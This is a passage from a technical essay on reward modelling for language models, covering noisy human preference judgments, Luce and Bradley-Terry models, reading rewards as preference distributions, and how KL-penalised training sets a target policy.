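In real annotation, the noise also depends on whether people notice the flaws. Suppose response A gives the correct dose of a medicine, response B is the same text with a glaring spelling mistake, and response C is the same text with a dose ten times too high. The annotator nearly always sees the spelling mistake and picks A over B 99% of the time. She would consider the wrong dose far worse, but she notices it only one time in five and guesses otherwise, so she picks A over C 60% of the time. The reward gap is 4.6 for the spelling mistake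 and 0.4 for the overdose. If she compares B with C, she'll usually pick C because she sees only B's mistake, so even the ranking doesn't reflect what she cares about.

Economists have tried to build the ease of a comparison into the model. In *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023), the preference probability depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance that represents how dissimilar the two options are. Two texts that are identical except for a small flaw in one are then easy to compare, so people can choose consistently between them even if the difference in utility is small. He and Natenzon point out that earlier models, including those of Luce and the economist Gérard Debreu, do not account for this dissimilarity. Those models also require strong transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as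 often as B beats C. A Bradley-Terry reward model has the same restriction.

### What economists have proved about noisy choice

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences if the noise can take any form that averages out to zero. They describe this result as well known among specialists but rarely stated. For example, suppose A seems better than B by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and worse by 3 units on the other 40%. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B is better by 0.6 units on average.

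Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of their examples, a person can take 1 for certain or a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and her attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the gamble only 40% of the time, but its average utility is slightly higher than that of the certain payment, because when she likes the gamble she likes it a lot. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would get her preference backwards. (This takes her average utility to be her true preference, which one could dispute.)

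Each step from choices towards a cardinal scale therefore needs a further assumption. If the noise is symmetric, the response that wins more than half the time is the better one. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the analyst can rank two responses that nobody has compared with each other. For example, if Z beats X less often than it beats Y, X is better than Y. To get the size of the gaps in utility from choices alone, the analyst must also specify the curve that relates the gap between two responses to the probability that one beats the other. The Bradley-Terry model makes all three assumptions.

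Response times can replace some of these assumptions. People generally decide faster when the options differ more, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger momentary difference in utility produces a faster choice. Let $p$ be the probability that A beats B, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of choices of A and of B that take at most time $t$. They prove that A is at least as good as B on average if

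$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In other words, A must win at least half of the choices people make within any time limit, however short. In the 60% example above, people choose fastest when B seems better by 3 units, so B leads among the quick decisions and A fails the test despite winning overall. The researchers also show that the test never misses a true preference when the data come from a random utility model with symmetric noise or from a standard drift-diffusion model.

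With stronger assumptions, an analyst can infer more from response times. If the noise is symmetric and Z beats X slowly but beats Y quickly, then X is better than Y, even if nobody has compared the two. Speed should be measured by a percentile that depends on how often Z wins, rather than by the average time. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the analyst can calculate exactly how often X would beat Y without assuming a particular curve, such as the logistic or normal.

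Response times also make rewards easier to estimate. When people strongly prefer one response to another, nearly every label is the same, so the labels give little information about how large the gap is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that, for linear rewards, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding response times under a drift-diffusion model reduces this to polynomial growth. The paper's experiments used preferences over images.

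Text is a harder case, since people read at different speeds and long responses take longer to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within similar groups, such as the labels of one annotator. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. On synthetic data with simulated response times, their method needed 61–83% as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to match its accuracy or its recovery of the true gaps. But their language-model experiments used agreement between annotators in place of response times, so they don't show whether the time someone spends comparing two long answers reliably indicates how strongly she prefers one.

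### Is the ranking enough?

Sun and colleagues think that much of this precision is unnecessary. Developers want a reward model to find good responses, and the best response stays the best under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order. So a reward model needs only what they call order consistency, which means ranking responses as the true reward does, even if the gaps between the scores differ.

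An ordinary classifier can then provide the reward. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two separate examples, one labeled a win and the other a loss, instead of fitting the difference between two scores. They train a classifier to predict from a single response whether it won, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This reward estimates how likely a response is to win against a random alternative.

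They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, and varying amounts and quality of annotation. To test a reward model, they had the language model write 500 responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and scored it with a separate "golden" reward model, which they treated as the truth. Classifiers generally did better. With 40,000 comparisons and error rates from 5% to 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. When the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers consistently did better.

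These results are good evidence that a reward model can be useful for picking responses without the Bradley-Terry loss. The evidence is stronger because the simulated annotators in the tests of label quality made errors along a logistic curve, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But the golden reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, and the simulated annotators always picked the better response at least half the time, unlike the annotator who misses the overdose. Picking the best of 500 responses also uses only their order, so the test couldn't have detected any harm from wrong gaps between rewards.

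The gaps between rewards do matter when developers train a policy with a KL penalty. If three responses are equally likely under the reference model, β is 1, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy produces the responses 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 keep the same order but change the shares to 2%, 5% and 94%. The gaps also matter without a penalty when a developer has to choose between a policy that always gives the middle response and one that gives the worst or the best with equal probability. Both policies have an average reward of 1 under the first set of rewards, but under the second set the policy that mixes the worst and best responses averages 2 and is preferred.

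Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor does not change the policy if the developer multiplies β by that factor too. But no value of β makes rewards of 0, 1 and 4 equivalent to 0, 1 and 2, so the policy depends on the relative size of the gaps between rewards. The logistic and normal links can give different relative gaps for the same preferences. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and C 99% of the time, all three are equally likely under the reference model, and the developer tunes β so that the policy produces A three times as often as B. The policy will then produce A 99 times as often as C if the reward model used the logistic link, and 44 times as often if it used the normal link.

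## Can the reward be read as an annotator's preference distribution?

Luce's choice rule gives each option a positive weight without specifying what the weight measures. If the logarithm of the weight is a utility, the result is the random utility model. Dumoulin and colleagues take the weight itself to be a probability. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over the possible responses to a prompt, and that she chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities:

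$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1) + p^*(y_2)}.$$

If $p^*$ gives response A a probability of 0.03 and response B a probability of 0.01, the annotator picks A 75% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this a reasonable hypothesis about annotators but acknowledge that whether it is true is an empirical question.

### A reward that learns a distribution

Their Theorem 1 concerns an annotator who follows this rule exactly and who has some chance of seeing every pair of responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is then at its minimum when

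$$r(y) = \log p^*(y) + C$$

for some constant $C$, so that $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to $p^*(y)$.

The proof is short. The function $\log p^*$ is a score that fits the annotator's choices exactly, so minimising the loss recovers her preference probability for every pair, and with it her log-odds:

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \log p^*(y_1) - \log p^*(y_2).$$

Rearranging gives $r(y_1) - \log p^*(y_1) = r(y_2) - \log p^*(y_2)$. This holds for every pair, so $r(y) - \log p^*(y)$ is the same for every $y$.

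Dumoulin and colleagues tested this reading on a simulated annotator whose responses were numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's preference distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider peak at 2.5 with the other 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the range, simulated the choices with the Luce rule, and trained a small network on them (four hidden layers of 64 units). They then took the exponential of the learned reward and scaled it to a total of one. The result closely matched the annotator's distribution, including both peaks.

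Because the simulated annotator was built to obey the Luce rule, the experiment tests only whether training can reach the optimum, and in one dimension with plenty of data it can. Text is much harder. The researchers' language experiments also used 32,768 comparisons, but they allowed sequences of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 30,000, or about $10^{224}$ possible sequences. The comparisons still steered the model reasonably well. One explanation they offer is that a pretrained model proposes mostly natural text, so the comparisons need to cover far fewer sequences. Another is that preference training can push a model in the right direction without recovering the whole distribution. If the second explanation is correct, the practical success of preference training is little evidence that rewards have learned $p^*$.

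### People as part of a sampling algorithm

The idea of an implicit distribution behind choices comes from psychology experiments built around Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The algorithm keeps a current item $x$, proposes a variation $x'$, and moves to it with probability

$$\frac{p(x')}{p(x') + p(x)}.$$

Otherwise it stays where it is. Suppose the algorithm already visits items in proportion to $p$, and is as likely to propose $x'$ when at $x$ as $x$ when at $x'$. Then it moves from $x$ to $x'$ as often as from $x'$ to $x$, with a frequency proportional to $p(x)\,p(x')/(p(x)+p(x'))$. The proportions therefore don't change, and under mild conditions the algorithm approaches them from any starting point.

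This acceptance rule is Luce's choice rule. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, realised that a person could therefore do the accepting and rejecting. The computer shows her the current item and a variation, and the one she picks becomes the current item. If she follows the rule, her picks eventually become samples from the distribution that governs her choices.

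They also gave a reason why someone might follow it. Suppose she knows that one of two objects comes from a certain category and has to decide which. If she has no prior reason to favour either object, and both are about equally common outside the category, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the first one is the member is

$$\frac{p(x_1 \mid c)}{p(x_1 \mid c) + p(x_2 \mid c)},$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of objects in category $c$. To follow the Luce rule, she must also pick each object as often as she believes it to be the right one, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would always pick the likelier object.

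In the first experiment, participants learned to tell drawings of farmed fish from drawings of ocean fish. The heights of the farmed fish followed a normal curve, while those of the ocean fish were spread evenly. The average height and spread of the farmed fish differed across four groups. Participants then saw 240 pairs of fish and chose which fish in each pair came from the farm. For the 40 of 50 participants whose data the researchers kept, the samples had about the right average heights but tended to be too spread out. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people either misperceived heights slightly or chose more randomly than the rule predicts.

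Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, tested three wordings of the question: which fish came from the farm, which was a better example of a farm fish, and which was more likely to have come from the farm. For each wording, neither the average height nor the spread of the samples differed significantly from what people had learned, although with about 12 people per wording the test could have missed a moderate difference. In another experiment, eight people chose between stick figures with nine adjustable features, making about 1,000 choices each for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. The average figures looked like the right animals. When 80 other people compared them with averages from a standard classification task, 99% preferred the giraffe from the choice task, 73% the horse and 69% the dog, but only 25% the cat.

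The method was less successful with colours. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two colours better matched a word such as "lavender" or "chocolate". Many of the samples were poor matches, and changing the question or the size of the variations didn't fix the problem. Samples were much better when people adjusted a slider, which gives more information than a choice between two options.

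The fish experiments are the best evidence that choices can reveal a distribution, because the experimenters taught participants the distribution and could compare it with the samples. No one has an independent record of an annotator's $p^*$ to compare with a reward model. The tasks also differ, since participants judged where a fish came from or what a giraffe looks like, whereas annotators judge which response is better. Bayes' rule explains why beliefs about a category would take the form of the Luce rule, but that explanation doesn't apply to someone choosing the response she likes more.

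### The same choices under either reading

Suppose an annotator attaches utilities of 0, log 2 and log 5 to three responses and her judgments vary with standard Gumbel noise. She picks the second over the first 67% of the time, the third over the first 83% of the time, and the third over the second 71% of the time. Another annotator, who has no utilities but follows the Luce rule with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8, makes the same choices at the same rates.

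For any finite set of responses, exponentiating the utilities and dividing by their total gives a distribution, and taking the logarithm of a distribution gives utilities. More comparisons therefore can't show which kind of annotator produced the data. Theorem 1 assumes that $p^*$ exists and proves that training would find it, so a reward model's success at predicting choices is not evidence that $p^*$ exists.

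The psychologists who developed the sampling method make the same point. Sanborn and colleagues apply it to any non-negative function over objects, including utilities, categories and subjective probabilities. Harrison and colleagues derive the choice rule from noisy utilities. They say the utility may be the logarithm of a probability if the question is whether an image looks like a dog. If the question is how pleasant a chord sounds, which is closer to what annotators do, the utility need not correspond to a probability distribution, and the sampler visits chords in proportion to their exponentiated utility.

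Inconsistent choices mean different things under the two readings. Suppose an annotator picks A over B 75% of the time because she sometimes reads carelessly, and would always pick A if she paid full attention. Her choices of B are errors on the utility reading, but on the density reading they give B a third of A's probability, as if she wanted to see B some of the time. If she reads more carefully, B's share of the distribution shrinks, even though her tastes haven't changed.

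Sanborn and colleagues allow for this by raising the distribution to an unknown power:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)^\gamma}{p^*(y_1)^\gamma + p^*(y_2)^\gamma}.$$

A person with a large $\gamma$ nearly always picks the more probable option. Her choices then reveal only $(p^*)^\gamma$, which peaks in the same places as $p^*$ but with different heights and widths. The unknown exponent $\gamma$ has the same effect as the unknown noise scale in a random utility model.

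### What the density reading adds

The reward's free constant doesn't matter if the reward is a utility, but reading the reward as a log-probability fixes the constant, because probabilities must sum to one. Finding the constant for a separate reward model would require summing $e^{r(y)}$ over every possible response. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that a language model avoids this sum because its probabilities already total one. A developer can define the reward as the policy's log-probability for a response, $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$, and train the policy directly on the comparisons. If annotators follow the Luce rule, the loss then reaches its minimum when $\pi = p^*$.

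Using $p^*$ as the policy also assumes that responses should be generated with the probabilities in $p^*$. In the example with three responses, these are 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. A utility doesn't imply how often each response should be generated. Someone who picks tea over coffee three times in four may not want every fourth cup to be coffee. Dumoulin and colleagues say it isn't obvious that $p^*$ makes a good policy.

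If an annotator could choose from all possible responses at once, she would pick each response $y$ with probability $p^*(y)$ under Luce's full rule. This is one way to interpret the frequencies, but pairwise comparisons don't test the rule on larger sets. Sanborn and colleagues note that the rule fits choices between two items well but doesn't seem to extend to more.

Small error rates also matter a lot when the set of possible responses is large. Suppose an annotator picks a fluent response over a string of random words 999 times in 1,000, and there are a billion random strings for every fluent response. Each fluent response is 999 times as probable as each random string, but together the random strings make up all but about a millionth of $p^*$. A policy that matched $p^*$ would almost always produce nonsense, even though the annotator almost never chooses it. In practice, developers keep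 the policy close to a pretrained model, which rarely produces such strings.

### A density needs a unit

The simulated annotator with two peaks picks −2.5 over 2.5 in 73% of comparisons, because the narrow peak at −2.5 is 2.7 times as high as the wide peak at 2.5. But a policy that samples from her distribution produces numbers around 2.5 more often, because the wide peak contains more of the total probability. Her choices depend on the height of the curve at the two points she compares, while the policy's output depends on the area under the curve, which changes with how one measures the space of options.

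Suppose an annotator looks at squares with sides from 1 to 3 centimetres and is indifferent between all of them. The same choices make $p^*$ flat whether it is a density over side length or over area, but these are different distributions. If it is flat over side length, half the squares sampled from it have sides shorter than 2 centimetres. If it is flat over area, which runs from 1 to 9 square centimetres, only three eighths do.

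The problem also arises in the other direction. If we rewrite the distribution that is flat in side length as a density per unit of area, the density is proportional to 1/side, because the same small change in side covers more area near a large square. An annotator who applied the Luce rule to this density would pick the smallest square over the largest 75% of the time. With the density per unit of side length, the same annotator would be indifferent, even though both densities describe the same distribution over squares.

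A utility doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe an item, so a square is worth the same to someone whether she describes it by its side or its area. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) works out how a change of coordinates affects the function learned from comparisons. Each item keeps its value up to an overall constant, without the correction factor that a density would need. In this respect the learned function behaves like a utility. It becomes a density only when someone chooses a unit, called a base measure, and normalises with respect to it.

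A change of coordinates can alter the shape of a distribution. Sanborn and colleagues wanted to know whether the distributions for categories such as "apple" have one peak or several, so they first mapped their drawings of fruit into a space based on people's judgments of similarity.

For text, the obvious unit is a distinct sequence of tokens, but this is also a choice. Suppose an annotator picks A over B 75% of the time and considers eight paraphrases of B exactly as good as B. If A has a weight of 3, B and its paraphrases have a weight of 1 each, or 9 in total. A policy that matches $p^*$ then produces A only 25% of the time and some version of B 75% of the time, though she prefers A to every version of B. Counting meanings instead of token sequences would reverse these shares.

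### Short and long responses

The choice of unit is a practical problem because texts vary in length. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so each additional token lowers the product. Suppose ten tokens are possible at each position, so there are $10^{10}$ texts of 10 tokens and $10^{20}$ texts of 20 tokens. A model writes 20-token texts 99% of the time and 10-token texts otherwise, and it spreads its probability evenly within each length. Each short text then has probability $10^{-12}$, and each long text about $10^{-20}$. An annotator who followed the Luce rule with this distribution would almost always prefer a short text to a long one, even though 99% of the texts sampled from it are long.

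Dumoulin and colleagues suggest replacing the probability of the whole text with its average per token, meaning the geometric mean:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)^{1/|y_1|}}{p^*(y_1)^{1/|y_1|} + p^*(y_2)^{1/|y_2|}},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. In the example, the average is about 0.1 for a long text and 0.063 for a short one, so the annotator now prefers the long text 61% of the time.

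They tested both rules with small language models in place of annotators, training one on sentences of at most 20 tokens, one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and one on all lengths below 50. They then calculated how often each synthetic annotator would prefer a short sentence (20 tokens or fewer) to a long one (30 or more).

| Sentences the synthetic annotator learned from | Prefers short, Luce rule | Prefers short, length-normalised rule |
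|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 100% |
| All lengths | 99% | 36% |
| Long | 97% | 5% |

Under the Luce rule, even the model that had learned only from long sentences preferred short ones 97% of the time. With length normalisation, the figure fell to 5%. Dumoulin and colleagues consider the Luce result unrealistic, since an annotator has no reason to prefer short texts just because fewer of them exist. They add that people in real datasets slightly prefer longer responses.

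The experiment shows that the Luce rule is a poor description of an annotator whose $p^*$ looks like a language model. But it doesn't show that people follow the normalised rule, which also has odd consequences. Suppose two texts have 20 tokens each, and $p^*$ makes one a million times as probable as the other. The Luce rule predicts that the annotator practically always picks the more probable text, while the normalised rule predicts that she picks it only two times in three, because it takes the twentieth root of the ratio.

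### A family of preference-generating processes

Dumoulin and colleagues treat both rules as members of a larger family. In each, the annotator's choice depends on a score computed from her distribution:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\Omega(y_1) - \Omega(y_2)\big), \qquad \Omega(y) = f(y)\,\log p^*(y) + g(y), \qquad f(y) > 0.$$

The function $f$ controls how strongly the probability of a response affects her choices, and $g$ adds a bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on $p^*$.

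| Preference-generating process | $f(y)$ | $g(y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Luce rule | 1 | 0 |
| Luce rule with exponent $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| Length-normalised rule | 1 / length | 0 |
| Choice relative to a reference model | $\beta$ | $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ |

In the last row, which corresponds to DPO, the annotator responds to how much more probable a text is under $p^*$ than under the reference model. This amounts to changing the base measure from a count of texts to the reference model.

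Theorem 2 states that if the developer trains the policy with the same $f$ and $g$ that govern the annotator's choices, the loss is at its minimum when $\pi = p^*$. The first step is the same as for Theorem 1: the two scores can differ only by a constant. This means that

$$f(y)\log p^*(y) + g(y) = f(y)\log \pi(y) + g(y) + C,$$

and therefore $p^*(y) = \pi(y)\,e^{C/f(y)}$. Since $f$ is positive, a positive $C$ would make $p^*$ larger than $\pi$ for every response that the policy can produce, and a negative $C$ would make it smaller. Both distributions sum to one, so $C$ must be zero.

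The theorem makes the density reading more flexible, but it also makes $p^*$ harder to pin down, because the developer has to know $f$ and $g$ in advance. Comparisons can't reveal them. For any reward $r$ on a finite set of responses, and any choice of $f$ and $g$, there is a distribution that explains the data perfectly:

$$p^*(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) + C - g(y)}{f(y)}\right),$$

with $C$ set so that the probabilities sum to one.

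The two assumptions can imply very different distributions. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the annotator picks A 75% of the time, and the reference model produces A 10% of the time. Under the Luce rule, $p^*$ gives A a probability of 75%. If her choices are relative to the reference model with $\beta = 1$, A's probability divided by 10% must be three times B's probability divided by 90%, so A gets only 25%. A developer who wants to match the annotator's distribution can't use the comparisons to choose between these two policies.

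### Estimating a distribution from comparisons

Recent work on recovering densities from comparisons has mostly been about beliefs. Mikkola and colleagues want to learn what an expert considers likely, such as which settings of a learning algorithm she expects to work well, so that statisticians can use her opinion as a starting point. They assume that she follows a random utility model with utility $\log p$, where $p$ is her belief density. They state that recovering $p$ exactly requires knowing the type and amount of noise in her choices.

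An obvious shortcut would be to collect the winners and estimate their distribution. But the winners are more spread out than $p$, because a mediocre option still wins when its opponent is worse. Mikkola and colleagues prove that the winners' density $p_w$ nevertheless slopes in the right direction everywhere. If the options in the comparisons come evenly from the whole space, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \tau(x)\,\nabla \log p_w(x), \qquad \tau(x) = s\,\frac{\int P(x \succ x')\,dx'}{\int P(x \succ x')\,P(x' \succ x)\,dx'},$$

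where $\nabla$ denotes the slope and $s$ is the scale of the Gumbel noise. The factor $\tau$ measures how much the winners' density flattens the true one. With $s = 1$, it is 2 for an option that wins half the time against every opponent, and 10 for one that wins 90% of the time. The correction is therefore largest near the peaks.

Their method learns the winners' density with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, and then multiplies its slopes by an estimate of $\tau$. They tested it on simulated experts, with 1,000 comparisons per dimension. They measured error by how far probability must move to turn the estimate into the truth. On five targets with two or four dimensions, the method more than halved the error of the best earlier method, but on a target with 16 dimensions, the error fell by only 9%. The method handled some wrong assumptions about the noise,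 but when the true noise was about six times the assumed level, the error on one two-dimensional target rose from 0.37 to 0.60.

Mikkola and colleagues also used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, in place of a human expert, and collected 220 of its comparative judgments about what California houses are like. Each judgment covered eight features, such as the number of rooms and the income of the area. The distribution estimated from these judgments resembled real housing data on several features, but it had an implausibly long tail for the number of occupants. They propose that the approach could turn one person's comparisons of generated images into a distribution over the images that suit a prompt, but they didn't test this, and none of their experiments used human judgments.

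Other studies that recover distributions this way also ask about likelihood or fit. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), people chose which of two correlations was more likely to be the true relationship between a pair of variables. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* uses questions such as which of two faces is a better example of a happy face. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) applies the method to GPT-4, asking it to pick the colour that better matched an object. A developer could similarly ask annotators which response a good assistant would be more likely to write. Sanborn and Griffiths's argument from Bayes' rule would then apply more directly, but the answers would describe what annotators expect of a good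 assistant, which may differ from what they prefer.

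## How do the reinforcement-learning and density-estimation framings differ in the model they aim for?

Two developers with the same reward model and the same reference model can still aim for different policies. For example, an annotator who follows the Luce rule with $p^* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ over the only possible responses, A, B and C, picks A over B two times in three and A over C six times in seven. The reference model favors C instead, with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If the reward model has learned the annotator's choices perfectly, the rewards are $\log p^*$ up to a constant, or −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30.

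### Maximising the reward alone

The simplest form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the policy's responses. This average is a weighted mean of the three rewards, so it is highest only when all the weight is on A, which makes the optimum (1, 0, 0). A policy that always produced A would average −0.51, while one that copied $p^*$ would average −0.90.

The size of A's lead makes no difference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that split annotators 51% to 49%. Even if the rewards capture this split exactly, the policy with the highest average reward always produces the response that 51% prefer.

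Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They distinguish it from reward hacking, because a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have the same kind of optimum, and from poor exploration, because an algorithm that tried every possible text would still end up at the best one. Researchers have observed that models trained this way produce less fluent and more repetitive text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

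*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective. Under idealised learning dynamics, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with training time. In a simple version, each response's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. A's reward exceeds B's by log 2, so A's odds against B double with every unit of training time. The odds start at 2 to 3 under the reference model and reach 683 to 1 after ten units.

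### The KL penalty sets a target distribution

The usual objective subtracts a KL penalty with weight β. Its solution follows from a rearrangement. Leaving out the prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right adds up to some number $Z$ over all responses, so dividing it by $Z$ turns it into a probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes

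$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The policy $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ is therefore the only optimum, and maximising the penalised reward is the same task as matching this distribution. In the example with β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by $p^*$ gives 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, 0.26, gives the optimal policy (0.46, 0.35, 0.19).

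For any two responses, $Z$ cancels. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the solution in this form:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Under the optimal policy, the log of the ratio of A's probability to C's is the sum of log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, from the reference model and (log 6)/β, or 1.79/β, from the rewards. The optimal policy therefore produces A more often than C only if β is below 1.96. At β = 4 it produces C 41% of the time and A 26% of the time, even though the annotator prefers A to C six times in seven.

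GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same ratio to explain why penalised training can still produce little variety. When β is small, modest differences in reward produce very large ratios of probability. When two responses have the same reward, the second term is zero, so their ratio is the same as in the reference model. For example, if the reference model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another and both earn full marks, the optimal policy also writes it nine times as often, however low β is. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a loss of diversity is the natural result of reaching the target, so the target itself should change. Their method raises the reward of good but rare responses until they are as probable under the target as a good common one. With β = 0.1, the rarer proof would need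 an extra reward of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22.

Some developers stop training early instead of relying on a strong penalty. In the simple dynamics described above, an unpenalised run that stops after $t$ units of time ends exactly at the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1/$t$. Real training is more complicated, but this equivalence illustrates why Xiao and colleagues don't expect early stopping to remove the bias they find in the penalised target.

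### Is this Bayesian inference?

The KL-penalised solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and normalises the result. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In one of their examples, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the solution is then the reference model's distribution over texts, given that they are inoffensive. If the reference model could produce only two texts, equally likely and with a 90% and a 30% chance of being inoffensive, their probabilities would become 75% and 25%. Adjusting a policy to minimise its divergence from such a posterior is a standard technique called variational inference.

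Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximising reward without a target distribution makes the model degenerate, whereas matching a target works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of such matching is generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. It performs comparably to KL-penalised training, but no choice of reward turns it into ordinary reward maximisation. They conclude that the penalised method succeeds because it matches a distribution. One can still call the penalised method reward maximisation by adding $\beta(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log\pi)$ to the reward, but they object that nothing in reinforcement learning justifies choosing that reward.

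The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a chatbot that never swears can define the target as the reference model with every text that contains a curse removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. She can then train a policy to approximate this target, or leave the model unchanged and discard samples that contain curses. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

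In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reinforcement-learning algorithm is necessary. The Bayesian derivation gives a loss but no way to minimise it, since the reward model scores finished texts and one can't differentiate through the sampling of words. Their method repeatedly samples a batch of responses, such as 16, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the language model on them with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Across 100 runs with varied settings, reward increased in 85% of the SuperHF runs and 15% of the runs with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This is good evidence that developers can do without that algorithm, at least in the version tested. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian account, because picking the best of a batch only roughly approximates the posterior.

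The mathematical equivalence doesn't show which framework is right. The two forms of the objective are equal for every policy, so any success of KL-penalised training supports both descriptions equally. The comparison with unpenalised training shows that average reward alone is a bad objective for text, but a defender of reinforcement learning can accept this and treat the penalty as part of the objective. The equivalence also concerns the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which aims to understand RLHF as conditioning a model on evidence, leaves open whether the result holds in practice. Korbak and colleagues mention a regularity that their view doesn't explain: during RLHF, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model.

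The equivalence also doesn't determine what the reward means. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula, with $e^{r/\beta}$ as a "pseudo-likelihood", to rewards learned from human preferences and to rewards from checking whether an answer is correct. The formula would also give a posterior for a reward for using the letter "e". Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, so their argument is compatible with reading the reward as a utility, as $\log p^*$, or as a fitted quantity with no further meaning.

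If the reward is $\log p^*$, the evidence can be described as a match between two independent draws, one from the reference model and one from $p^*$. In the example, the draws match 26% of the time, and when they do, the shared response is A, B or C with probabilities (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), which is the optimal policy for β = 1. For β = 0.1, ten independent draws from $p^*$ would all have to match the draw from the reference model. This counts the annotator's distribution ten times, as if ten independent sources had supplied the same evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't justify the repeated counting, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

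They also concede that some tasks, such as translation or summarization, may need only the single best output. Even then, they see two benefits in keeping a full distribution. It shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that use the whole distribution often find better translations than the single most probable text. Both benefits concern the model's internal probabilities, so neither requires giving the user a random draw.

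### Aiming for the preference distribution itself

In the density-estimation framing, the target does not depend on the reference model. When the reward is the policy's own log-probability, the best-fitting policy is $p^*$, which in the example is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for any reference model.

Reinforcement learning can aim for the same distribution. Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the optimal policy match the preferences in the reward model, and found that it had to be essentially the log of the policy's own probability. The objective becomes

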